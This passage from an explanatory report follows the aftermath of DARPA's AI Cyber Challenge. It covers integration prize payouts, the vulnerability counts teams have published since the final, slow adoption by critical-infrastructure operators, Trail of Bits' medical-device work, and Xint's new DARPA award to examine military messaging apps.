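### The $1.4 million for integration

DARPA and ARPA-H announced the extra prizes to get the technology into software that matters to critical infrastructure. Each finalist could earn up to $200,000, in steps of $10,000. According to Cybersecurity Dive, DARPA reviewed which projects the teams proposed to examine and followed the teams' dealings with the maintainers. By the time the programme ended in March 2026, the teams had found 83 vulnerabilities in more than 30 projects, including Android, Linux, SQLite and the data-storage tool Redis.

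DARPA paid out $830,000, or 59% of the money. This is exactly $10,000 for each of the 83 vulnerabilities, even though the article gives $10,000 as the maximum per project. Several teams may have earned prizes for the same project, or the 83 may be a count of awards. The money seems to have rewarded teams for finding and fixing flaws, which is useful but falls short of integration in the sense of a maintainer running one of these systems on every new change.

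### Flaws found since the contest

Some teams have published their own counts of what they found in real software after the final.

| Source of the reports | Flaws | Projects | Confirmed by maintainers | Fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fuzzing Brain | 62 | 26 | 43 | 36 |
| Team Atlanta, using OSS-CRS | 25 | 16 | 17 | 9 |
| 42-b3yond-6ug | 22 | Not given | Not given | Not given |

The first row comes from FuzzingBrain's *Impact at a Glance* and the others from Woeste, who reports that 12 of 42-b3yond-6ug's flaws were in the Linux kernel and related components. Some of these flaws may also be among the 83 from the prize programme, so adding the totals could count some flaws twice.

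The confirmed and fixed flaws are the best evidence that the systems are useful outside the contest, since a maintainer had to agree that each was real. Fuzzing Brain's 36 fixes exceed the total number of zero-days found in the final, whichever count is used. But the figures do not include the time people spent checking reports. They also come from developers running their own systems, which is easier than having a stranger run them.

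### Companies, hospitals and government

Operators of critical infrastructure have been slower to adopt the technology. When the contest ended, Axios wrote that the tools could help water systems, rural hospitals and local governments, which often lack the time, money or staff to improve their defences. But in 2026 Tyler Nighswander of Theori told Cybersecurity Dive that the company had agreements with "fewer than five" critical infrastructure organisations. Some other organisations did not understand how the systems would work on their equipment, some thought their own staff were enough, and some wanted help but could not get permission.

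Cybersecurity Dive considers Trail of Bits' work on medical devices with the Department of Health and Human Services the biggest success so far. Trail of Bits reports that it has fixed many vulnerabilities, but gives no number. The work draws on the team's experience from AIxCC, but the company had to build an entirely new system because medical device software usually comes in compiled form and Buttercup, its second-place entry, works on source code. The work may be part of a separate ARPA-H programme, since ARPA-H's *UPGRADE launches to fortify medical devices against cyber threats* lists Trail of Bits among the organisations developing automatic repair for hospitals.

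Trail of Bits argues that the contest's systems are much cheaper than using a general model such as Claude directly, which it says could cost a company $50,000 to $75,000 before anyone noticed. Trail of Bits has a stake in the comparison and doesn't report testing both approaches on the same code. General models can now find flaws from little more than a short prompt, so such a test would help a company decide whether a specialised system is still worth maintaining.

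### DARPA's award to Xint

Theori sells its technology through a commercial service called Xint. It has also used Xint to find flaws in the PostgreSQL database, Redis, Python and the kernel of Apple's operating systems.

On 29 September 2026 Xint announced a new DARPA project to examine messaging applications used across the US military, including ones developed internally. Business Wire's *DARPA Selects Xint.io to Research Source Code Vulnerabilities in Critical Messaging Applications* (2026) names Theori as Xint's parent company and Brian Pak as chief executive of both. Xint will work on source code and on compiled programs, which the Cyber Grand Challenge machines worked on in 2016.

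Xint announced the award itself and did not state its value. The only measured result in the announcement comes from the application for the project, in which a one-hour scan found three flaws that crashed the Android version of Signal, an encrypted messaging app. Signal's maintainers fixed them in version 8.11. All three were uncaught exceptions, or errors the program failed to handle. They could stop the app from working, but Xint does not claim in the announcement that they exposed anyone's messages, which is the greater danger for military users.
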